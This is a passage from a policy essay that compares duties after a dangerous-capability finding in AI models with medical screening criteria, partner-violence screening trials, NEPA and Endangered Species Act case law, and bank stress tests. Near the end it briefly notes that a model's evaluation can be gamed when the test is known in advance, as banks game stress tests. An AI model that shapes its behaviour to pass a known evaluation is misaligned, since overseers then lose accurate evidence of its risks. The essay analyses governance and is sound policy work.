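Finally, people have rights that limit intervention. A student who has made a foolish joke has a right to an education and to privacy, and a wrongful suspension can do lasting damage. Much of the school procedure exists to protect students from an excessive response. Delaying a model's release violates no comparable right of the model, though it can hurt the developer and people who would have used the model for good purposes. Those losses matter, but they are mostly of money and time, so a developer needs less evidence to hold back a model for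 a month than a school needs to exclude a child.

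## Medical screening

In medical screening, doctors test people who seem healthy and have not asked for help, hoping to find a disease early, whereas threat assessment usually begins after somebody's behaviour has worried other people. Doctors have therefore had to consider whether a test is worth running if nobody can do much about a positive result.

### Ten conditions for a screening programme

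The best-known answer comes from Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*. The World Health Organization commissioned the book from Wilson, a doctor at the British Ministry of Health, and Jungner, who ran a hospital laboratory in Sweden. They proposed ten conditions:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
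3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
5. There is a suitable test.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost is reasonable in relation to medical spending as a whole.
10. Screening is a continuing process, not a single campaign.

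Only two of the ten, suitability and acceptability, concern the test itself. The International Society for Neonatal Screening still uses the list as the framework for testing newborn babies, in its *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025).

Wilson and Jungner thought that the ability to treat the disease was perhaps the most important condition for screening. Someone who feels well and learns they have a disease may face anxiety, further tests and years of unpleasant treatment. The diagnosis is worth having if early treatment improves the outlook, but otherwise the patient gains nothing and telling them can do "actual harm". In at least one survey, people whose lung cancer was found on a routine X-ray did little or no better than those who went to a doctor with symptoms. Wilson and Jungner therefore doubted that mass X-rays for lung cancer were useful, and suggested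 putting more effort into warning people about cigarettes.

A treatment is also no use to patients who can't get it. Much of the work of a national cervical cancer programme, for example, is making sure that women who test positive can get a diagnosis and treatment.

The policy on whom to treat matters because many measurements have no natural dividing line. Blood sugar varies continuously across a population, and by one common criterion about 13% of adults in England and Wales would have counted as diabetic. Nobody knew whether treating the milder cases helped. Wilson and Jungner advised programmes to treat only established disease and to study the borderline group in randomised trials. They wanted those trials done quickly, because once doctors routinely treat a condition, leaving a control group untreated seems unethical, and nobody can then find out whether the treatment works.

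### Identifying partner violence without treating it

Screening for partner violence is a good test of this reasoning, because a clinic can identify abused women with a few questions but can't easily make them safe. *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life* (Klevens, Kee and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomised trial at ten clinics in Cook County, Illinois.

Women in one group answered three questions on a computer, including whether anyone had hit or otherwise hurt them in the past year. Those who screened positive watched a short video encouraging them to seek help and received a printed list of shelters, hotlines and other services for abused women. Every woman in another group got this list without answering the questions. The control group got only a list of general services, such as legal aid and counselling.

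| | Screened, with the list if positive | List only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 909 | 893 | 898 |
| Interviewed a year later | 801 | 772 | 791 |
| Physical quality of life | 46.8 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Mental quality of life | 48.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Contacted a partner-violence agency | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Reported violence both before and after enrolling | 10.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

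The quality-of-life scales run from 0 to 100, with an American average of 50. None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups also had similar numbers of hospital visits and lost workdays.

Most of the women had not been abused, so these averages could hide a benefit to those who had. Klevens and colleagues therefore looked at the 346 women who reported violence in the year before they enrolled. Of these, 68% experienced it again the following year, and only 14% contacted an agency. Screened women were almost twice as likely to contact one as women in the control group, but that could have been chance, and their health was no better. With about 115 abused women in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Fierce Healthcare's *Screening for partner violence doesn't improve outcomes* reports that the women's use of health services still did not differ after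 three years.

In an earlier Canadian trial, reported in *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings*, MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues (2009) recruited 6,743 women at 26 emergency departments and clinics in Ontario. The 3,271 women in the screened group filled in a questionnaire before their appointment, and their clinician received any positive result and decided what to do. The other 3,472 filled it in after the appointment.

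For 18 months, the researchers followed the women who had disclosed abuse. Violence recurred for 46% of the screened women and 53% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 2.12). Screened women's quality of life improved slightly more, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for missing data. More than 40% of the women in each group had dropped out, so the trial is weaker evidence than the one in Illinois.

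In both trials, women got a list of services or whatever help a clinician chose to offer, so the trials can't show whether screening would work if good help followed. Karen Roush, an editor at a nursing journal, was therefore right to object in *Domestic Violence Screening* to headlines that treated the Illinois results as proof that screening was ineffective. The Canadian women also reported no harm from being asked, so the main argument against this kind of screening is that it wastes time and money.

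These results are a warning about disclosure duties, but they apply better to recipients who don't control the source of the danger. An abused woman with a list of phone numbers doesn't control it, and neither does a hospital that the government advises to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. But a developer that learns its model is dangerous can change the model or keep it off the market, and developers have fixed many of the flaws that the British institute reported to them.

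### How American advice links screening to care

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of medical experts, recommends screening women of reproductive age for partner violence and all adults for depression. In both cases, it links the benefit of screening to what happens afterwards.

USPSTF's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) advises clinicians to evaluate women who screen positive for partner violence and, if appropriate, provide them with, or refer them to, "evidence-based interventions that include multiple components and ongoing support". The panel had reviewed three trials, with a total of 3,759 women, that compared screening with no screening. It found no benefit when only brief help followed screening.

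Longer support for pregnant women and new mothers did better. One trial offered four to ten counselling sessions. Among the 306 women who had screened positive for partner violence, the odds of further violence were about half those in the comparison group (odds ratio 0.48). Of two home-visiting programmes lasting one to two years, one significantly reduced abuse, while the reduction in the other could have been due to chance. The panel's advice goes somewhat further than this evidence, because it also covers women who are neither pregnant nor new mothers, who were not the focus of the successful trials.

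The panel's advice on depression used to state the condition more prominently. In 2016, USPSTF said clinicians should screen with adequate systems in place for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The main recommendation in its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) is only to screen. USPSTF explains in a note below it that, to achieve the benefit, it is important to evaluate people who screen positive and, if appropriate, provide or refer them for evidence-based care. In a later passage on implementation, it adds that "adequate systems and clinical staff are needed".

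The evidence for depression screening is stronger. Across eight trials with 10,244 participants, screening programmes reduced the odds of depression about six months later by 40%. Most of these programmes also helped to manage patients' care, so the reduction can't all be credited to the questionnaires. Outside trials, that help is often missing, and only 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset. The panel only gives advice and can't penalise a clinic that screens patients and then does nothing for them.

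### Huntington's disease and the value of knowing

A finding can be useful even when there is no treatment. Huntington's disease is an inherited condition that gradually damages the brain, usually from middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show, years before any symptoms, whether they did. There was no cure when the test was introduced. Most people at risk have preferred not to know, but some wanted the result because it helped them decide whether to have children and how to plan their work and finances.

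Offering a Huntington's test to people who seek one is compatible with Wilson and Jungner's conditions, which apply to programmes that offer tests to people who haven't asked for them. Someone who seeks the test has already decided that knowing is worth the distress it may bring.

A Huntington's test can help a patient plan even though the disease has no cure, and findings about AI models can have the same kind of value. If a hospital learns that models can now break into networks like its own, it can replace old equipment sooner, even if nobody can withdraw the models. But while the patient receives the test result, the hospital can't prepare if the developer keeps its finding private. This is a reason to require disclosure where mitigation is impossible, as it may be once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

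### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

Widespread screening for thyroid cancer did a great deal of harm in South Korea, even though the country had a treatment and the facilities to deliver it. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate remained stable. According to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016), diagnoses rose from 6.3 to 47.5 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2009, mostly because doctors were detecting more small tumours. The annual cost of the disease rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010.

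In a commentary quoted by MinnPost (2014), Welch argued that if screening had been saving lives, deaths should have fallen, or at least risen more slowly as the disease spread. The likelier explanation is overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have troubled the patient. The alternative is that a real increase in dangerous cancers cancelled out the lives saved, but the two would have had to match almost exactly for years.

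Many of these patients had surgery. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes the Korean paper on the consequences. Most patients need thyroid medication for life. Among more than 15,000 who had the operation, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs calcium levels, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. Providers also had a financial reason to continue screening. Welch told The ASCO Post that screening finds many nodules, which lead to many paid biopsies.

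The tumours were real cancers, not false positives, and a more sensitive scan would have made the problem worse. A dangerous-capability finding can also be correct without leading to any harm, perhaps because attackers already have an equally good tool or because defenders fix the flaws first. A law that required the strongest response to every confirmed finding would harm honest users, as Anthropic's filters already do when they block most of biologists' research tasks.

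A mitigation duty can allow for this by requiring a response proportionate to the risk. Wilson and Jungner recommended following up borderline patients without treating them, and a developer could similarly monitor a model closely before restricting it. A developer can also loosen an overly strict filter, while removing a thyroid is permanent. But Korean doctors could see from two decades of death records that they were overtreating people. AI developers have no comparable records, so they may find it hard to tell an unnecessary restriction from one that prevented an attack.

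### Who consents and who bears the risk

A patient can refuse a test, or accept it and refuse the treatment, and mostly bears the consequences personally. The public bears much of the risk from a frontier model and has not agreed to it. A developer therefore can't cite Wilson and Jungner's second condition for screening, that an accepted treatment exists, to justify not testing for a danger it doesn't know how to fix. Before release, the developer can always withhold the model, which removes the risk of public misuse even if no filter works.

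The condition about facilities applies more directly to AI. Anthropic met it for Claude Opus 4 by preparing its ASL-3 protections early, but OpenAI's framework listed no safeguards for a Critical model when the company first suspected that Astra was one.

Screening for infectious disease is a closer comparison to AI evaluation than screening for cancer, because an untreated patient endangers other people. Health authorities introduced mass chest X-rays mainly to control the spread of tuberculosis, and only secondarily to prolong the patient's life. Wilson and Jungner accepted fairly many false alarms from a screening test but wanted very few missed cases, partly because a person with undetected tuberculosis could infect others. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability should take more precautions than a doctor would with a patient whose blood sugar is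 slightly high.

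## Environmental review and endangered species law

Two American statutes give federal agencies very different amounts of freedom after a finding of environmental harm. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must study the damage a project would do and publish its findings, but it may then approve the project anyway. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency cannot go ahead with a project found to probably threaten a protected species' survival unless there is an acceptable alternative.

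### What NEPA requires

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement covers the expected harm, any harm the agency could not avoid, and the alternatives. Other agencies and the public comment on a draft, and the agency responds in the final version. NEPA sets no limit on the harm, much as California's SB 53 sets no limit on the risk from an AI model.

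The study is supposed to reveal problems before the agency commits money to the project. It also warns other people, who may be able to do something about the harm even if the agency can't.

### A ski resort and a herd of deer

The leading case on mitigation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The U.S. Forest Service studied five options and recommended a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time.

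The Forest Service expected the ski slopes to do little damage. It was more worried about the construction that would follow on private land in the valley. Smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces could push air pollution past the state's limits, and new development would take winter range from the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department warned that the loss could exceed 50%.

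The study listed possible remedies, such as zoning to protect the deer's winter range and limits on wood stoves. But it described them as conceptual, and most were up to the county or the state. The Forest Service decided to issue a permit in 1984, and four organisations opposed to the resort sued.

In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the opponents. It read NEPA as requiring agencies to mitigate the harm from their projects. The Forest Service therefore had to develop the necessary measures before granting the permit and explain them in detail in its study. If it could not properly estimate the effect on the deer, it also had to analyse the worst case.

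The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. Its main reason was that NEPA prescribes a process, not a result. The Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had studied the harm properly, it could decide that skiing was worth the loss of every deer in the herd.

The Court also thought it would be odd if the Forest Service could not act until the county and state had settled on their own mitigation measures. This argument is weaker, because the Forest Service could have held back the permit until they did. It had already made the permit depend on an agreement with them about mitigation. The Ninth Circuit had objected that the agreement gave no assurance that anyone would carry out its vague aims. The Supreme Court replied that NEPA doesn't require such an assurance, since it doesn't require mitigation.

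Agencies must still discuss mitigation in reasonable detail. The Court explained that judging how serious a harm is requires knowing whether a small expense would remove it or a vast one would barely reduce it.

The Court accepted a 1986 decision by the White House's environmental council to stop requiring agencies to analyse the worst case. The council dropped the requirement after critics pointed out that anyone could imagine a still worse case by adding another assumption. Agencies instead had to summarise the credible scientific evidence about unlikely but severe harms. A precautionary rule for AI needs a similar limit, because without one testers could never rule out enough possible harms to satisfy it.

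### Promising mitigation to avoid a full study

NEPA can still lead to mitigation indirectly. When an agency is unsure whether a project's effects would be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. If it finds no significant impact, it doesn't have to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

Suppose a planned road would drain a large wetland. The agency could spend years on a full study, or it could move part of the road, promise to restore another wetland nearby, and conclude that the remaining harm would not be significant. Lawyers call that conclusion a mitigated finding of no significant impact. The agency takes on a duty to mitigate that NEPA would not have imposed, in return for a quicker approval.

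There is little systematic evidence on whether agencies keep these promises. They are tempted not to, because an agency gets its approval immediately, while a damaged wetland may take a decade to recover, if it recovers at all. A promise is more reliable if the agency writes it into a permit, with a deadline and money for monitoring. The permit for Sandy Butte, for instance, required the developer to control erosion and replant disturbed ground. The Forest Service imposed these conditions under its authority over its land, not under NEPA.

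Agencies' incentive to promise mitigation also depends on how burdensome the full study is. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. That should save much wasted effort, but agencies now have less to gain by promising mitigation to avoid a study.

### The railway decision of 2025

The Supreme Court reduced the burden further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal board that approves railways held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published a study of over 3,600 pages. It approved the line in December 2021 after concluding that the benefits outweighed the harm.

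A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that its own project might encourage, and that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to include. Even if a study is flawed, a court doesn't necessarily have to cancel the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better study.

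All eight participating justices agreed on the outcome, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), though three did not join the main opinion. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, complained that opponents had turned a modest reporting duty into a way of blocking projects, including wind and solar farms. Agencies wrote ever longer studies to protect themselves from lawsuits. Construction of the Utah railway had not begun more than three years after its approval. A duty to disclose can therefore be burdensome even though it forbids nothing. But the threat of delay also gave opponents some power to bargain for mitigation, which the decision reduces.

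### The dam and the snail darter

In *Robertson*, the Court contrasted NEPA with the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Section 7 of that act requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions, including projects it only funds or authorises, are not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of an endangered or threatened species. Agencies must also avoid destroying or damaging habitat that the government has designated as critical.

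The Supreme Court first tested how strict this duty was in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, had begun building the Tellico Dam in 1967. According to Lexplug's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill Case Brief*, the zoologist David Etnier discovered a fish called the snail darter in August 1973, four months before Congress passed the act. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975 and determined that the dam's reservoir would flood its only known habitat. TVA tried to move some of the fish to another river, but the government did not consider this sufficient.

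By then TVA had spent more than $100 million and nearly finished the dam. It argued that the act should not apply to a project already well under way when Congress passed the law. The Supreme Court found no such exception in the text. It concluded that Congress had intended to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and upheld an order barring TVA from filling the reservoir. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the opinion, according to EBSCO, and he would not weigh the value of the fish against the value of the dam.

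The case shows that a late finding can leave few options. Before construction, TVA could have considered another site or design, but in 1978 it could only finish the dam or abandon it. An AI developer that first tests for a dangerous capability after training is in a somewhat better position, because it can still add safeguards or restrict access.

### The exemption committee

Less than five months after the ruling, Congress amended the act to create the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials led by the Secretary of the Interior. It soon acquired the nickname "God Squad" because it can allow a project that may drive a species to extinction. According to Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee* (2026), it may normally grant an exemption only if it finds that:

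- no reasonable and prudent alternative exists;
- the project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of any alternative that would conserve the species;
- the project matters regionally or nationally; and
- neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources.

The committee must also hold a hearing, explain its findings and require measures to reduce the harm. The last condition in the list discourages agencies from building first and asking for an exemption later.

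The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers then got Congress to exempt the dam by statute, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* recounts. TVA completed the project. The snail darter survived because people had moved it elsewhere, and the government later reclassified it from endangered to threatened.

A strict duty may not last if its first use stops a popular project, because legislators can change the law. An exemption procedure gives them an alternative to doing so, and the committee's refusal shows that officials may apply one seriously. But Congress also created a much easier exemption by requiring the committee to exempt any project if the Secretary of Defense finds this necessary for national security.

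Nobody used that exception until 31 March 2026, when the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026) reports that the committee had not met for 30 years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that lawsuits under the act threatened the country's energy supply, according to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* (2026). Agencies no longer have to consult wildlife experts about these activities, though environmental groups have sued to block the exemption.

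The six questions give very different answers for the two statutes.

| Question | NEPA | Endangered Species Act, section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A federal project that would significantly affect the environment | A finding that a federal project is likely to jeopardise a listed species or damage its critical habitat |
| Who decides? | The agency that builds, funds or approves the project | That agency, after a federal wildlife service gives its opinion |
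| What must follow? | A published study that discusses mitigation; the agency need not adopt any | An alternative that avoids the harm, or no project |
| By when? | Before the agency approves the project | Before the project goes ahead; the service normally has 135 days for a formal opinion |
| Who checks? | The courts, with substantial deference to the agency | The wildlife service during consultation, and the courts if someone sues |
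| What exceptions exist? | Projects without significant effects, including some whose harm the agency promises to reduce | Exemptions by the committee or by Congress |

### How often the stricter law stops a project

Most consultations under section 7 are informal. If a project is likely to harm a listed species, the agency begins a formal consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the service expects the project to jeopardize the species' survival, it must suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives", which Ya-Wei Li described in testimony to Congress as measures that avoid jeopardy by reducing or partly offsetting the harm. These measures can still burden people. For example, High Country News reports that protecting the Delta smelt, a small Californian fish, sometimes leaves farmers with less irrigation water.

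*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analysed all 88,290 consultations the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015, and found that no project was stopped or extensively altered because of a finding of jeopardy or damage to critical habitat. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely divergent views of Section 7 consultation described in PNAS articles* gives the breakdown.

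| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 81,461 | 6,829 |
| Median length | 13 days | 62 days |

Only two of the consultations ended in a jeopardy finding, and HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act* reports that neither led to substantial action.

Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group with an interest in showing that the act does not hold back the economy. But their figures are also awkward for conservationists, because a law that never stops a project may not protect species well.

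One explanation for the small number of jeopardy findings is that agencies change their projects early. Malcom and Li noted that some agencies were talking to the Fish and Wildlife Service well before consultation began and proposing less harmful projects as a result. If an agency moves a planned dam to another river before asking for an opinion, the data don't count it as a dam that the law stopped. If so, the severe consequence works mostly as a threat, and the small number of findings is a sign of success.

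The other explanation is that officials avoid the finding because its consequences are so severe. *How agency charged protecting endangered animals ignored them instead* (Common Dreams, 2015) reports that Li himself asked why the Fish and Wildlife Service had "virtually ceased" to find that projects threatened a species' survival. An official who expects a jeopardy finding to bring lawsuits and angry calls from Congress may decide that the evidence falls just short.

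The change over time somewhat supports this second explanation. A 1991 count, also cited by Common Dreams, recorded 350 jeopardy findings in 73,560 consultations, or about one in 210. In the later data the rate was about one in 44,000. The two counts may not be fully comparable, and agencies have had decades to learn which projects cause problems. But early changes to projects would have to be very effective to explain a 200-fold fall.

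Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, examined 24,893 consultations by the National Marine Fisheries Service between 2000 and 2017. About 0.3% ended in a jeopardy finding, a low rate but more than 100 times that of the Fish and Wildlife Service. This difference makes the Fish and Wildlife Service's rate harder to explain. Marine projects may be more dangerous to the species they affect, and the two services may also apply the same law differently.

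Neither dataset is enough to answer the question, because neither records what agencies would have proposed without the law. Independent biologists could reassess a sample of approved projects without knowing the official result. If they found many cases of jeopardy that the service had missed, avoidance would be the better explanation.

The marine data also show why the agency that wants a project should not be the only judge of its effects. The agencies and the marine experts agreed about those effects in 79% of cases, but when they disagreed, the agencies had underestimated the harm 71% of the time. In 22 consultations, an agency concluded that its project would not harm a species that the experts thought it would jeopardise. AI developers have a similar reason to underestimate the danger of a model they want to release, and a duty to stop would strengthen it unless someone else could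 overrule their finding.

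## Bank stress tests

American bank regulators use a formula in which the consequence grows with the size of the problem. By contrast, a jeopardy finding under the Endangered Species Act can stop a project altogether, which may be one reason officials make so few such findings.

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and checks whether its remaining capital would meet a required minimum. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky loans more heavily than safe bonds. If a bank has $100 billion of assets weighted this way and $12 billion of capital, its ratio is 12%. A recession that cost it $3.6 billion would reduce the ratio to about 8.4%.

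### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other supervisors began testing the 19 largest US bank holding companies. All 19 already met the ordinary capital minimums, but investors had been losing confidence in them for two years.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports the stress test results. Supervisors assumed a recession deeper and longer than most forecasters expected. In that scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with a Tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6% and a common equity ratio of at least 4%. Tier 1 is a fairly broad category of capital that includes common equity, the part that absorbs losses first.

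Ten banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. By the time supervisors published the results in May, the banks had sold assets, restructured their capital and earned more than expected, which reduced the gap to $74.6 billion. The banks had 30 days to write a plan for supervisors to approve and six months to carry it out. Supervisors encouraged them to raise the money privately, but they could also apply to the US Treasury for capital. In November the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten banks had together added more than $77 billion of common equity.

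### The European test of 2010

A year later, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a test of 91 banks, which held 65% of the European Union's banking assets. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reports that seven banks would fall below a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reports that analysts had estimated the shortfall could be as large as €90 billion.

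Ireland's two largest banks were among those that passed. Bank of Ireland had €933 million more than it needed and Allied Irish Banks had €352 million more, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. But RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* reports that Allied Irish Banks passed on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. Without that money it would have been roughly €7 billion short, about twice the total shortfall CEBS reported for all 91 banks.

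In November, huge problems in its banks forced Ireland to accept a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Finance ministers endorsed the €85 billion package on 7 December. EUobserver reports that Olli Rehn, the EU's economy commissioner, defended the July tests and called Ireland a one-off case. But Dexia in Belgium and Bankia in Spain also needed significant restructuring within months of passing the next European test in 2011.

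### Severity, disclosure and public money

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum after the recession | 6% Tier 1 and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 |
| Estimated probability of the scenario | About 10% for house prices, 15% for growth and unemployment | About 5% for growth |
| Banks below the minimum | 10 of 19 | 7 of 91 |
| Time to close the gap | Six months, after 30 days to plan | Agreed with national supervisors |
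| Public money available | From the US Treasury | From national governments |

The probabilities come from *Stress-testing banks in a crisis* (2010), in which the European Central Bank (ECB) compared the two tests. They suggest that Europe's scenario was at least as severe as America's, though the ECB had helped design the European scenario and had an interest in defending it.

The European test was lenient in other ways. It required only Tier 1 capital, and on that measure the American banks would have had virtually no shortfall either, because nearly all of their $185 billion gap was in common equity. CEBS also counted €169.6 billion of government support as capital. It marked down government bonds held for trading but not those held as longer-term investments. It also did not test whether banks would run out of cash. A severe scenario does little good if the regulator leaves out important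 risks or counts the wrong kind of capital.

The two cases differed little in disclosure. Both sets of supervisors published results for each bank, and the Europeans also expected banks to disclose how much they had lent to each EU government. The Americans published their methods two weeks before the results, though, while CEBS released both on the same day.

The ECB says that public money was available on both sides of the Atlantic. But the credibility of a promised rescue depends on the government's finances, and Ireland could no longer afford to support its banks alone. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, a comparison of tests in the United States, the EU, Ireland and Spain, argues that authorities must state early how they will use the results and who will pay to fix any weaknesses found.

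The same study found that American financial shares rose by almost 20% in the six months after the 2009 results, and became much less volatile. After the European results, bank shares were fairly stable, but the cost of insuring government debt against default continued to rise. In March 2011 Ireland published a new test, for which an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, estimated loan losses. The study reports that the test gained credibility only six months later, when the IMF confirmed that the findings were shaping plans to recapitalise and restructure the banks. Irish financial shares then rose by nearly 80% in six months, though from a very low base.

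Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, also found a large positive reaction to the American test. They concluded that the governance of a test can matter more to investors than its technical elements. But researchers disagree about how strongly markets respond. A literature summary in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists several studies that found significant effects and two that found little or none.

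This evidence does not isolate a single cause, because there were only a few crisis tests and governments and central banks were taking other emergency measures at the same time. Share prices also measure investors' confidence, which can be misplaced. The evidence best fits the view that a test needs a credible standard and a credible plan for the banks that fail. The 2009 test had both, and the public money probably also made it easier for supervisors to publish bad news.

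### A buffer set by the test result

The 2009 capital target was temporary, but the Federal Reserve now uses its regular stress tests to set lasting capital requirements for individual banks. Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1* lists the parts of these requirements: a minimum of 4.5% in common equity, a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge for the largest banks.

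A bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the test projects that a bank's ratio would fall from 12.0% to 8.4%, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.2%.

- Projected fall: 12.0 − 8.4 = 3.6 percentage points
- Buffer: 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2%
- Total requirement, without a surcharge: 4.5 + 4.2 = 8.7%

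A bank that entered the recession with 8.7%, lost 3.6 points and paid out 0.6 would finish at exactly 4.5%. The buffer is therefore just large enough to cover the loss and the payout. The tested bank already has 12.0%, so it doesn't need to raise money.

If the bank's capital ratio later falls to 8.7% or below, the capital rules automatically limit what it can spend on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The limit is a share of the bank's recent profits, as the rules define them, and that share shrinks as the bank uses up more of its buffer.

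| Bank's capital ratio | Share of the buffer left | Most it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.7% | All | No limit under this rule |
| Above 7.65%, up to 8.7% | More than 75% | 60% of recent profits |
| Above 6.6%, up to 7.65% | More than 50%, up to 75% | 40% |
| Above 5.55%, up to 6.6% | More than 25%, up to 50% | 20% |
| 5.55% or below | 25% or less | Nothing |

At 7.2%, for example, the bank has 2.7 points of its 4.2-point buffer left, or 64%. If the rules count $2 billion of recent profits, it may pay out up to $800 million that quarter. The rest stays in the bank and helps rebuild its capital. The limits apply without an official having to declare the bank unsafe, and it can continue to lend and take deposits. Below the 4.5% minimum, regulators can take much stronger action.

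Because the consequences are graduated, a small error in the test usually leads to a small error in the remedy. If a threshold separated normal business from a complete stop, a small error could have a much larger effect. The formula still depends on official judgement, because the Federal Reserve chooses the hypothetical recession and the models that estimate the losses. The Fed can shrink every large buffer by making the scenario milder, without changing the formula.

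### Volatile results, gaming and secret models

Banks complain that their requirements change too much from one year to the next. A different scenario or model can raise a bank's buffer even if its business has barely changed, which makes it hard to plan lending and dividends.

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. Governor Adriana Kugler voted for the proposal but acknowledged that it would base the requirement partly on outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. For example, if a bank takes on more risk and the projected fall in its capital ratio doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 points, the average is 3.6. With dividends unchanged, its buffer would be 1.2 points smaller than the newer test alone would require.

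Another objection is that the Federal Reserve did not fully disclose its models. A bank could receive a costly requirement without being able to check the calculation, and outsiders could not easily find mistakes in it. However, secrecy makes the test harder to game. If a bank knows that the scenario will include a collapse in commercial property, it can sell property loans before the test and buy assets that lose less value in the scenario. Its score improves, but it may be no safer in a real recession. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that a Federal Reserve official acknowledged that publishing scenarios early could encourage this. AI developers can prepare for a known evaluation in much the same way.

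The Federal Reserve nevertheless decided to invite public comment on its models. In February 2026, it froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would allow the board to correct deficiencies in the models. Barr, a governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the freeze kept the buffers at "outdated levels". He thought the comment process would cause the tests to stagnate.

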